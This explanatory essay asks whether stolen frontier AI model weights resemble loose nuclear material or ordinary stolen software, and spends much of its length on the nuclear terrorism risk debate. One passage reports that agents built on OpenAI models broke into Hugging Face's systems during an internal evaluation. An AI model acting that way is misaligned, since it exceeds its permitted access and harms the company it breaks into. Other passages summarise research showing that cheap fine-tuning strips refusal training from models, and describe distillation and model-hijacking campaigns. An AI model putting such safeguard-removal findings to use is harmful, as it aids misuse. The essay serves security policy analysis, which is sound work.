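# Stolen frontier AI model weights: are they more like loose nuclear weapons or ordinary stolen software?

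## What is taken when model weights are stolen, and what are the two comparisons?

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce the weights of a single frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time), and they keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Anyone who obtained a copy could run the model without the company's consent, and probably without its knowledge. People who think about AI security disagree on how bad that would be. Some treat stolen weights as a missing weapon and borrow language from efforts to keep nuclear bombs away from terrorists. Others answer that a model is a file, that thieves often take files from technology companies, and that very few of those thefts have led to disaster.

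### What the weights are

A large language model generates text through arithmetic. A program cuts the user's text into short pieces called tokens, turns each one into a list of numbers, and multiplies and adds those numbers with the model's weights, layer after layer. This produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts every weight to make the predictions slightly better. The model's abilities, from writing French to finding bugs in software, are stored in the values of the weights, and nobody programs them in by hand. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, defined weights in 2024 as the learnable parameters that encode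 a model's core capabilities.

To run a finished model, a person needs the weights, a program that matches the model's structure, and chips with enough memory to hold them. Theft is attractive because running the model does not require the training data or the huge training cluster. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

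Security specialists use the word "exfiltration" for copying data out of the systems meant to hold it. It is more exact than "theft" because the original stays where it was. The developer still has its model, so nothing is missing and customers notice no change. The thief can also make more copies, each as good as the first, and pass them to others, so the person who steals the weights and the person who does harm with them may never have met.

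### Four events that are easy to confuse

Someone who steals a model's weights has a complete copy of the model on hardware they control. They can run it for as long as they like and alter it, without leaving a record with the developer.

Unauthorised use of a model is a smaller loss than theft of its weights. An intruder can operate the model on somebody else's servers but gets only its answers. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency while the victims paid the bill. Unauthorised use can also happen without an intruder. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that unreleased OpenAI models briefly appeared in a menu of the company's coding tool, and that some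 customers tried them, without obtaining the weights, before the menu changed back. In all such cases the owner can end the access by closing an account or fixing a setting, which the victim of a weight theft can't do.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The student gains some of the teacher's ability but doesn't obtain its weights. The technique is common and often legitimate, as the law and policy site Just Security explains, but the campaigns that came to light in February 2026 used fraudulent accounts and evaded the teacher's defences. US agencies later attributed large campaigns to six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within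 a few months of the US frontier but can't bring them level with it. Stealing a frontier model's weights would close that gap completely, at least for that model.

Finally, a developer may publish weights on purpose, and these open-weight models have many ordinary uses. After an AI agent broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 for its forensic analysis. The model ran on the company's own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it went to an outside firm, according to comments on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A published model and a stolen one work the same way for someone who wants to misuse them, but anyone can download the published one, while a thief may prefer to keep the stolen one secret.

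### What happens to the safeguards

Developers limit harmful use with safeguards, and these live in two different places.

Some safeguards run on the developer's servers, around the model. Filters screen what users type and what the model answers, monitors check for suspicious patterns across conversations, and staff ban accounts. These safeguards aren't part of the weights, so a thief who copies the weights doesn't get them, and the developer can't see what happens on the thief's machines.

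Other safeguards are in the weights themselves. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen copy still refuses them at first. But whoever holds the weights can undo much of this with a little further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model Meta had published, for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with roughly a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Refusal training is usually thought to change how the model responds without removing the underlying knowledge. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and retraining a much larger frontier model would cost more, but still very little compared with building it.

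The servers aren't a perfect barrier either. Zhan and colleagues, in the same collection, removed the protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. A developer who notices this can shut down the service, but has no equivalent way to disable a file on someone else's disk.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a partial exception, because the model never learns it and an attacker has to teach the missing knowledge instead of switching a refusal off. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that such filtering resists harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, at some possible cost to useful abilities. They also note that OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight gpt-oss models for harm before release and reported that the results stayed below its threshold for high capability. Protection built in during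 training can therefore help, but it is far from standard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the technical reports of popular open-weight models and found no mention of tamper-resistance training for several of them, including GLM-4.5 and LG's EXAONE-Deep. A company that never plans to publish its weights presumably has even less reason to make them resistant to tampering.

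Together, these points explain why *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip the model's safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale.

### Has it happened?

According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft from a frontier developer seems to have become public in the year since, although it is hard to be sure that none has. Weights have leaked, however. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online after the company had shared it with researchers.

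AI companies have lost control of information other than model weights. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, recalled that a Google engineer had left with more than 500 documents about chip design. According to Value the Markets, Anthropic exposed details of its then unannounced model Mythos in a public database in 2026, and later left nearly 2,000 source code files open for about three hours. Source code and chip designs are valuable, but nobody can use them to run a frontier model without its weights.

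The clean record is only somewhat reassuring. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer may not know about a theft, and one that does know may not have to disclose it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes this argument from the Hugging Face break-in and calls for stronger rules on sharing such information. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not reveal until five days later that agents built on its own models had carried it out during an internal evaluation. The record is therefore good evidence that no thief has yet caused a visible catastrophe with frontier weights, but much weaker evidence that no state has secretly taken a copy.

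### The nuclear comparison

The best-known version of the nuclear comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. At a Vector Institute conference in Toronto on 9 February 2024, he said that releasing large models openly was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", the American chain of electronics shops. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) also reports that he went on to warn that bad actors can then fine-tune the models for all sorts of bad things.

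If the holder still has to fine-tune the model, then the weights resemble fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) more than a finished bomb. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without fissile material, and producing it takes an industrial effort that only states have managed so far. Likewise, almost nobody can afford to train a frontier model. Someone who steals the weights skips that main obstacle, and the remaining work costs little by comparison. On this argument, it makes sense to guard the weights, just as governments guard uranium.

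Hinton's comparison requires two steps to be easy, and the evidence for them is very different. The first is turning stolen weights into a working model without safeguards, which fine-tuning experiments show is cheap. The second is using that model to cause a catastrophe, which still requires someone to act in the world on the text and code it produces.

Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, has spent his career defending open software. Yet in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he also likens an open-weight model to a bomb that its maker gives away with no sure way to defuse it. He argues that believing in Linux doesn't commit anyone to sharing every dangerous thing. He grants that the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and is concerned about later ones.

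Hinton and Lessig were both talking about publication, and their point applies only partly to theft. Theft is worse in one way, because a stolen frontier model is likely to be more capable than anything free to download. But if the thief is an intelligence service that guards its copy as closely as the developer did, the public still can't get the model.

### The software comparison

The opposing view starts from what thieves usually do with stolen code, which is to sell it, copy the product, look for flaws in it or demand a ransom. Most of the damage falls on the owner. Such theft is common and can be very expensive, and in a few cases it has hurt large numbers of bystanders. But defenders repair the flaws, and the stolen version becomes outdated as the owner improves the product. A thief who wanted to build a business on the stolen code would also need staff, customers and updates. On this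 view, the likely buyer of frontier weights is a rival company or state, and the main losses are money and technological lead.

The software comparison is limited because a general-purpose model can help with nearly any task a person describes to it, while an accounting program only does accounting. The mild consequences of past software thefts may therefore reflect how narrow those products were. On the other hand, most of what people want from a general-purpose model is harmless, which limits the nuclear comparison too. It would be strange to call plutonium in private hands a public good, but Amodei, who fears biological and cyber misuse, uses that term in the Anthropic statement for open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.

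| | Nuclear weapons and fissile material | Frontier model weights | Ordinary stolen software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Very scarce; states control production | A few developers; weaker models are free | Plentiful |
| Copying | Impossible | Exact and almost free | Exact and almost free |
| Detectability | Stock checks and radiation detectors can reveal a loss | No missing item; network logs may show the transfer | No missing item; network logs may show the transfer |
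| Recall | Possible if someone finds it | Impossible once copies spread | Impossible, but the owner can fix flaws and change keys |
| Equipment needed | Specialised facilities and skills | Servers with AI chips | An ordinary computer |
| Shelf life | Thousands of years for the material | The lead over free models may last about a year or less | Until the product changes |
| Legitimate uses | Few, mostly reactors and research | Very many | Whatever the product is for |
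| Worst outcome | Destruction of a city | Disputed; might include mass-casualty attacks | Costly disruption of many organisations |

Weights behave like software in the rows on copying, detection and recall, which makes them harder to defend. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) lists 1,300 radiation detectors at US ports and the complete removal of weapons-usable material from over a dozen countries among the successes of nuclear security. Neither measure has a counterpart for a file. The shelf-life row favors the defender. Bengio and colleagues estimated that leading closed models were less than one year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a stolen model quickly loses its edge even though it works as well as it did on the first day.

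### Threat models, marginal risk and the four conditions

Arguments about stolen weights often go wrong because the two sides have different thieves in mind. The remedy is a threat model, an explicit account of who might attack, why, by what route and with what result. One might start with a rival state stealing the weights to catch up in AI, another with a criminal group buying a leaked copy and using it for fraud, and a third with a small group seeking help with a biological attack. The same theft could lead to all three, but their likelihood and the damage they cause would differ greatly.

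Within each threat model, the useful quantity is marginal risk, which is the risk the theft adds beyond what the attacker could already do with free open-weight models, hosted models whose safeguards can be bypassed, search engines and human experts. Stealing a better model adds little if a fraudster can do the job with a free one, but it may add a great deal if only the stolen model can help with a step that would otherwise stop the attacker. Bengio and colleagues, writing about open releases, warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate and that small increases add up. Each new model moves the baseline, so a series of increases that each look acceptable can produce a large total increase in risk.

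Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a widely read 2004 book on nuclear terrorism, lists four conditions an attacker must meet: motive, means, opportunity and organisational capability. Detectives already look for the first three. Allison adds the fourth because people who want to do something but lack the skill to use the means available "remain only potential risks". The absence of any one condition is enough to prevent the attack.

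In Allison's view, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, motives for terrorism against the United States multiplied, the means of killing large numbers of people became easier to get, and opportunities were everywhere, but terrorists lacked organisational capability. Most were "technically challenged", and Allison warned that the situation could change overnight if they gained technical skill. Stolen weights clearly add to an attacker's means but don't create a motive. People disagree about whether a sufficiently capable model also adds organisational capability, by standing in for the engineers and planners that such groups have found so hard to recruit.

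## Why did many experts expect nuclear terrorism?

People who argue for guarding model weights like uranium draw on an older argument that governments can keep terrorists from getting a nuclear bomb by locking up the fissile material. In their first 2004 presidential debate, George W. Bush and John Kerry both called nuclear terrorism the most serious threat to American security. Some of the best-informed experts thought an attack within ten years was more likely than not.

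### Inevitable and preventable

Allison made the best-known version of the argument in his book *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004). He claimed that an attack was inevitable on the path governments were then following, but that a feasible and affordable set of measures could reduce the risk to nearly zero. Critics thought these two claims were contradictory.

Allison later reconciled the two claims with a calculation he took from the investor Warren Buffett. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent every year, at least one attack within 50 years is almost certain (99.5 percent). If governments cut the yearly chance to 1 percent, the chance of no attack in 50 years is 60.5 percent. Allison meant that an attack was inevitable if the yearly risk stayed high, and much of the book was about how to lower that risk.

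Allison added a forecast because early readers told him that officials in Washington would want to know about the near future. He wrote that, without significant new measures, terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within a decade. He later backed this forecast with bets.

A chance of just over half in ten years is about 7 percent a year. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, thought this estimate too low. Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, told Congress in 2007 that he put the risk to American and European cities at 20 percent a year, which compounds to almost 90 percent over a decade. Security experts polled for Senator Richard Lugar in 2005 gave an average estimate of 29 percent over ten years.

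These numbers are far apart, and nobody could check them against past cases because no such attack had ever happened. The alarmed experts shared the view that some groups want to kill on this scale and that the main obstacle is getting fissile material. They reasoned that these groups can't make the material but might steal or buy it, because many sites guard it badly, and that a capable group with enough of it could probably build a crude bomb.

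### Who wanted a bomb

For a long time, specialists doubted that terrorists wanted to kill large numbers of people. Brian Jenkins, a leading American terrorism researcher, wrote in 1975 that they seemed to want "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (Allison, 2009) recounts how Jenkins reversed this judgement in 2006. By then, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and al-Qaeda had killed about 3,000 people in the September 11 attacks.

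Most of the evidence that terrorists wanted nuclear weapons concerned al-Qaeda. In 1998, its leader, Osama bin Laden, called getting weapons of mass destruction "a religious duty". The 9/11 Commission concluded that the group had been trying to acquire or make nuclear weapons for at least ten years.

*Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016) summarises what a special CIA team pieced together about al-Qaeda's nuclear weapons programme in the two years after the 11 September attacks. Abdel Aziz al-Masri ran the programme and reported directly to bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri. It had got as far as testing conventional explosives in the Afghan desert. In the weeks before the attacks, bin Laden and al-Zawahiri discussed nuclear weapons at length with two leading Pakistani nuclear scientists. The scientists had helped to found a supposed charity for projects in Afghanistan,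 and according to Allison its board included three Pakistani generals and the owner of Pakistan's largest foundry.

Al-Qaeda kept trying to get nuclear weapons after it lost its base in Afghanistan. In 2002 and 2003 it tried to buy three objects in Saudi Arabia that it believed were Russian nuclear weapons, and it commissioned a religious ruling that authorised nuclear attacks on American civilians.

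All this is strong evidence of intent, since a group that wanted only publicity is unlikely to have kept trying for a decade. It is much weaker evidence of ability, because meeting two scientists does not provide a team that can build a bomb, and anyone who shops for a stolen warhead is likely to meet swindlers. The Islamic State later reportedly spent more than a year trying to buy "red mercury", a mythical bomb ingredient. Bunn and colleagues read that search as a possible sign of nuclear intent, but also as a sign that the buyers had no real expertise.

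The people closest to the intelligence were less inclined to think al-Qaeda was incompetent. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen led the US government's effort after 2001 to find out whether the group had weapons of mass destruction, and he later published a timeline of its attempts to get them, *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*. He thought al-Qaeda was patient and more sophisticated than most people believed. Deccan Herald quotes his argument that it could easily have carried out small attacks if it had wanted to, which would mean it was waiting to carry out something larger. That inference is shaky, because a group whose leaders are dead, in prison or in hiding would also carry out few attacks.

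Bunn and colleagues worried about the Islamic State because at its height it had more money, territory and recruits than al-Qaeda ever had, and it had shown that it could manage large projects over long periods. There was no public evidence that it had a serious nuclear weapons effort. The most troubling sign came in November 2015, when Belgian police found hours of secretly recorded video of the home of a senior official at a nuclear research centre. The people who had the video were linked to that month's attacks in Paris, but investigators never established its purpose.

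### Where the material could come from

*Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (Bunn and Wier, 2006) calls it "virtually inconceivable" that terrorists could produce their own fissile material. It cites a US Defense Department estimate that producing it accounts for 90 percent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. A terrorist group would therefore have to get material that a state had already made.

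Bunn and Wier put the world's stock of nuclear bomb material at more than 2,300 tons, enough for over 200,000 bombs, in hundreds of buildings in more than forty countries. Security ranged "from excellent to appalling", and military sites were usually better guarded. Bunn (2006) wrote in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* that some civilian research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. In 2005, CIA director Porter Goss told senators that enough Russian material was unaccounted for to make a weapon. It may not have been stolen, since poor bookkeeping leaves the same gap, but Goss said he couldn't offer any assurance about where it was.

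The best evidence that thieves could get at the material comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps a database of incidents that states report voluntarily. NEI Magazine reports that the database held 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025. That total is a poor guide to the risk of a nuclear bomb because it includes lost radioactive sources, contaminated scrap metal and other material that could never produce a nuclear explosion. The agency classes 359 of the incidents as connected, or probably connected, with trafficking or malicious use.

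Cases of weapons-usable material are far rarer. Bunn and Wier counted 18 seizures that the states concerned had confirmed by 2005. An IAEA summary for 1993 to 2014, which Bunn and colleagues quote, lists 13 incidents with highly enriched uranium and three with plutonium. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives later totals of 12 and two, presumably because the agency reclassified some cases. Most cases involved grams of material, and no seizure reported by 2016 was large enough for a bomb. An attempted theft from a Russian facility in 1998 may have involved nearly enough.

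Most of the traffickers were amateurs who wanted money. The IAEA describes their planning as ad hoc and finds that they lacked resources and technical skill. It adds that a few recent incidents looked better organised and involved people with a history of trafficking, according to a summary from the American Institute of Physics. More than half of all recorded thefts of radioactive material happened during authorised transport, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

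Oleg Khinsagov, a Russian whom police arrested in Georgia in 2006, was a fairly typical seller. He was carrying 100 grams of highly enriched uranium as a sample and looking for a buyer for the kilograms he said he could supply. A case in Moldova in 2011 was more worrying. The smugglers claimed to have nine kilograms of highly enriched uranium and access to plutonium, and a real buyer from Sudan was trying to purchase material from them. The uranium closely resembled material that police had seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and in Paris in 2001. Bunn and colleagues infer that smugglers may have been selling from one stolen stock since the 1990s. Moldovan police believed that the ringleader, a retired Russian colonel, was still at large.

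This short list is less reassuring if many thefts are missing from it. Allison points out that in all 18 early cases, nobody had reported the material missing before it was seized. The owners' controls had failed each time, and the thefts were discovered because someone tried to sell the material. A theft by someone who already had a buyer might never have been recorded in the database. Bunn accepts that the record may be skewed in this way, but he argues that unless it is very badly skewed, finding a trading partner is itself a major barrier, because each side has to fear that the other is a swindler, a killer or a policeman.

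### From material to a bomb

Bunn and Wier argue that a small group might be able to build a nuclear bomb even though Iraq, the example sceptics often cited, failed despite having many engineers and spending billions of dollars. They say Iraq spent its money on producing the nuclear material, which terrorists would not need to do if they stole it. One crude device would also be enough for terrorists, even if it might not work well, while an army needs weapons that are safe to store, reliable, and small enough for a missile or a fighter aircraft.

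Bunn and Wier conclude that a capable, well-organised group with enough fissile material might well manage to build a nuclear bomb, and that there would then be "few grounds for confidence that they would be unable to use it". Government studies had reached similar conclusions since the 1970s. In 2005 a presidential commission reported that US intelligence agencies had thought al-Qaeda could build a crude device if it obtained fissile material.

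The experts who took the threat seriously disagreed about how hard this step would be. Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs, called it "very easy" for anyone who had the material. Bunn and Wier are more cautious, ranking a nuclear attack among the hardest a terrorist group could attempt. They note that there was no known evidence that either al-Qaeda or Aum Shinrikyo, the two richest and most capable groups to have tried, had assembled the necessary skills. Nobody had tested the claim with a real group and real material, which would have settled it. Professional weapon designers are also poor judges of what amateurs in hiding would find easy.

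### Bunn's model

Bunn expressed the argument as a mathematical model. It starts with the number of groups that have decided to attempt nuclear violence and have some chance of succeeding. Each group has a yearly probability of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or the material for one. An attempt can take one of four routes, each with its own chance of success. The group must then turn what it has obtained into a working bomb, deliver it, and set it off.

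In a worked example, Bunn assumed two groups, each with a 30 percent chance of making an attempt in any year. That comes to six expected attempts in a decade. He divided them among the four routes as follows.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with help from insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
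| Transfer by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

An average attempt therefore has a 20 percent chance of obtaining the material. Bunn put the chance of then making a working bomb at 40 percent, and the chance of delivering and detonating it at 70 percent. Multiplying the three (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7) gives 0.056, so about one attempt in eighteen ends in a nuclear explosion. The chance that all six attempts fail is 0.944 to the sixth power, or 0.71, which leaves a 29 percent chance of at least one attack in ten years. Lugar's poll had produced the same figure. Allison cites the match to defend his own view, but Bunn says it is a coincidence.

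No single factor dominates, because the model multiplies them. Halving the chance of getting the material, building the bomb or delivering it lowers the ten-year probability to about 16 percent, and halving the number of attempts has almost exactly the same effect. Insider theft matters most among the four routes. If it never succeeded, the probability would fall to 17 percent, whereas ruling out transfers by states would only lower it to 28 percent.

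That last comparison mattered politically in 2006 because President Bush had called rogue states the most likely source of such weapons for terrorists, and this belief was part of the rationale for invading Iraq. Bunn thought a state would almost never give terrorists a bomb, since it would lose control of the weapon and risk annihilation if anyone traced the bomb back to it.

Unlike the model's other inputs, the number of groups that want a bomb and are able to make a serious attempt could easily be zero. In that case the model gives a risk of zero, however badly governments guard their uranium. Bunn thinks there is a reasonably strong case that the number was zero from the start of the nuclear age until the late 1980s, and he put it at one or two when he wrote.

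Several of the inputs look high compared with Bunn's own evidence. He knew of three to six attempts to acquire a weapon or material in the previous fifteen years, which suggests a yearly chance of 10 to 20 percent per group instead of 30. With those values, the model gives a chance of 11 to 21 percent for the decade. He found no confirmed case of terrorists raiding a site to steal nuclear material, no successful insider theft that terrorists seemed to have instigated, and no evidence that any group had asked a state for a bomb. However, undetected attempts would raise the estimate, and Bunn chose 30 percent partly to allow for them.

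Bunn also used the model to compare policies. If better security halved the success rate of both kinds of theft, cut black-market success by 40 percent and discouraged a fifth of attempts, the ten-year risk would fall from 29 to 14 percent. He calculated that a counterterrorism campaign that eliminated a fifth of the groups and cut the remaining groups' chance of success by 40 percent would reduce the risk further, to 9.4 percent. But that calculation mistakenly uses the yearly probability of an attack (0.034) instead of the probability per attempt (0.056). The correct result is about 15 percent, which makes the two policies nearly equal.

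In the model, a limited number of groups make a limited number of attempts, so the total amount of material in the world matters much less than the security of the weakest sites, and security money should be spent accordingly. A site with material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with material for ten, because thieves need only enough for one bomb and will look for the site with the weakest security. For AI, this would mean worrying less about how many copies of the weights a careful developer keeps and more about the least careful developer with a comparable model.

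Experts disagree about whether anyone should put numbers on such a risk. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, a paper in the *European Journal of International Security*, cites estimates that differ by up to nine orders of magnitude and argues that any figure for the likelihood is misleading. It recommends using models to find out where experts disagree. Bunn claimed little more than that for his own model. He wrote that the risk can't be calculated reliably, and invited readers who disliked his numbers to put in their own.

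### Why low odds could still justify action

Someone who rejects all the probability estimates so far could still accept the policy, because the expected loss also depends on the size of the harm. Bunn and two co-authors estimated in 2003 that a bomb somewhat smaller than the one dropped on Hiroshima, detonated at Grand Central Station in New York on a working day, could kill half a million people and do about $1 trillion of direct damage. Researchers at RAND estimated that a nuclear explosion at the port of Long Beach, California, would have immediate indirect costs of more than $3 trillion worldwide. Both scenarios assume that the terrorists reach an exceptionally valuable target, and an explosion in a less crowded place would kill far fewer people.

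Bunn's model assumed that a nuclear terrorist attack would cost a total of $4 trillion. With a 29 percent chance of an attack over ten years, the expected loss is $1.17 trillion, or more than $100 billion a year. With a 1 percent chance, the figure some less worried analysts preferred, it is still $40 billion, or $4 billion a year. A programme that halved even this small risk would be worth up to $2 billion a year.

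Allison went further in 2009, writing that, with consequences this large, the difference between a 1 percent and a 20 percent likelihood was "relatively insignificant" in deciding how to respond. This is true for cheap measures such as better locks, more guards and the removal of uranium from badly protected reactors, which are worthwhile at either likelihood, but not for expensive ones. A policy that costs $20 billion a year could be worthwhile if the risk is 20 percent over a decade and a waste if it is 1 percent. The expected-value argument can't justify a war, or heavy restrictions on a useful technology, without evidence that the odds are high enough.

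Prevention also has to happen where the material is stored. Governments know where their stocks are, Bunn argues, but once material has left the building it could be anywhere, and the problem of finding it multiplies "a thousandfold". He supported radiation detectors at borders but expected only modest results from them, and compared relying on them to a football team defending at its own goal line. The case for stopping theft at the source is even stronger for model weights, because nobody can recall them once copies have spread.

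## Why did sceptics think nuclear terrorism very unlikely?

Sceptics agreed that terrorists can't make their own fissile material and that governments should guard it, but they disputed how much a group could do after stealing it. John Mueller, an American political scientist and the best known of the sceptics, complained that studies of the threat considered each task in a nuclear plot separately and found that terrorists might manage it. A group with a fair chance at each task may still have almost no chance of completing them all. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller concluded that the likelihood of a terrorist atomic bomb was "vanishingly small".

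### Twenty things that have to go right

Mueller worked through the route that most experts considered the most likely, in which terrorists get highly enriched uranium with the help of corrupt insiders, build a crude bomb and smuggle it to its target. He listed 20 tasks the terrorists would have to complete, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Tasks | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | 5 | The terrorists find a poorly guarded source and reach it unnoticed. They bribe insiders, who stay loyal and hand over genuine material. |
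| Recruiting | 3 | Skilled and loyal specialists join, leave home without arousing suspicion, and work in a shop that nobody questions. |
| Building | 2 | The team has a usable design and makes no serious mistake. |
| Hiding | 3 | Nobody on the team talks, the neighbours suspect nothing, and the police find nothing. |
| Moving | 7 | Smugglers carry the material and later the bomb across borders, helpers receive the bomb in the target country, and it works. |

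Only two of the 20 tasks concern the technical work of making a bomb. Most of the others depend on people staying loyal and unnoticed for months or years, including criminals who could earn a large reward by informing. Mueller contrasts this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 19 hijackers had to be loyal, but apart from the pilots they needed little skill, and they never had to trust strangers or criminals. A nuclear plot needs many people who are both loyal and highly skilled. Mueller thought Allison greatly exaggerated the danger, but his list suggests that terrorists lacked organisational capability, and Allison thought so too.

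Mueller then gave the terrorists one chance in two of succeeding at each task, which he considered absurdly generous. Their chance of completing all 20 tasks would be (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. At one chance in three per task, which he thought somewhat more realistic, it would be (1/3)²⁰, or 1 in 3,486,784,401. Even with a hundred separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 10,000 at the higher rate and 1 in 35 million at the lower.

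He called these figures tentative, or perhaps just illustrative, but insisted that the chance was nothing like one in ten, one in a hundred or even one in a thousand. That is a much weaker claim than one in 3.5 billion, but if it is right, Allison's forecast was still badly wrong.

### Imperfect defences in layers

Michael Levi, whose book *On Nuclear Terrorism* appeared in 2007, studied the same sequence and reached a milder conclusion. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, he divided the debate into "nuclear zealots", who think an attack is almost certain, and "nuclear atheists", who put the odds close to zero. He wanted a third school that would accept that the odds were low and work to keep them low.

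Levi took his main idea from the IRA. After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the group told the British government that the IRA had to be lucky only once, while its targets had to be lucky always. Levi pointed out that terrorists also have to succeed at every stage of a long plot, because defenders can stop them at any one.

Defences can therefore be useful even if none of them is very good. Suppose a plot has four stages and the terrorists have an 80 percent chance of getting through each. They complete the plot 41 percent of the time. If better policing, border checks and guards reduce each chance to 60 percent, they complete it only 13 percent of the time, although each stage stops only 40 percent of the groups that reach it. Governments that look for one perfect barrier may dismiss measures that would help in combination.

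The odds of success also affect whether anyone tries. *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's review of Levi's book, highlights the finding that many terrorist groups, including al-Qaeda, are tactically cautious. Their members may be willing to die, but not in an operation that fails. Levi calculated that a group with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of ten hurdles would succeed only about one time in ten, and he thought such a group might well decide not to start.

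Levi and Allison both use drug smuggling as evidence but draw opposite conclusions from it. Allison cites figures showing that authorities seized about 36 of the 275 tons of cocaine bound for the United States through Mexico each year, or 13 percent, and asks why a bomb would be harder to bring in. Levi cites estimates that cocaine leaving South America had a 35 to 70 percent chance of reaching the United States. Drug smugglers can accept those odds because the shipments that arrive pay for the ones that don't. A group that has spent years obtaining material for one bomb would have nothing left to send if it were seized, so the border can deter that group even though, as Allison says, many drugs get through.

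Potter largely agrees with Levi but objects that the book never says exactly which "realistic" threats governments should plan for, and that it largely ignores the thousands of smaller battlefield weapons in the Russian and American arsenals. Someone who stole one of those weapons would avoid many of the obstacles that Levi's defence depends on.

### Why a state would keep its bombs

Terrorists could also avoid most of Mueller's 20 tasks if a friendly government gave them a bomb. Bunn thought this very unlikely because the government would fear retaliation. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press tested one assumption in that reasoning, that investigators would find out who was responsible.

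Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that giving terrorists the bomb makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and expects to stay anonymous. A leader who didn't care about retaliation could attack directly.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* reports that researchers used a database of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008 to see how likely attackers are to remain anonymous. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, reports that researchers had identified the attacker in only 40 to 45 percent of cases. The rate rises with the number of deaths, since governments investigate the worst attacks hardest. It was 73 percent for attacks that killed 100 or more people, and 97 percent (36 out of 37) for attacks that killed at least ten people on the territory of the United States or a major ally.

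These figures show only how often investigators identified the group that carried out an attack. Lieber and Press rely on a separate argument for tracing that group to a state that had helped it. Few terrorist groups have state sponsors, and those that do typically have only one. A government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and its rivals would probably know about the relationship. Of the countries that sponsored terrorism in 2013, Lieber and Press counted only Pakistan as having nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

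The argument is persuasive about a leader's deliberate choice, but less so about a bomb that leaves a state without the leader's approval. A reader of *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press's 2013 summary of their article, asked whether a government might blame the attack on a few rogue officers. Press answered that no sane leader would bet his life and country on his enemies believing that excuse. He granted that a weapon could fall into a rogue commander's hands if a regime collapsed, but called that a different danger. Leah raises a similar worry about renegade scientists such as Pakistan's A. Q. Khan.

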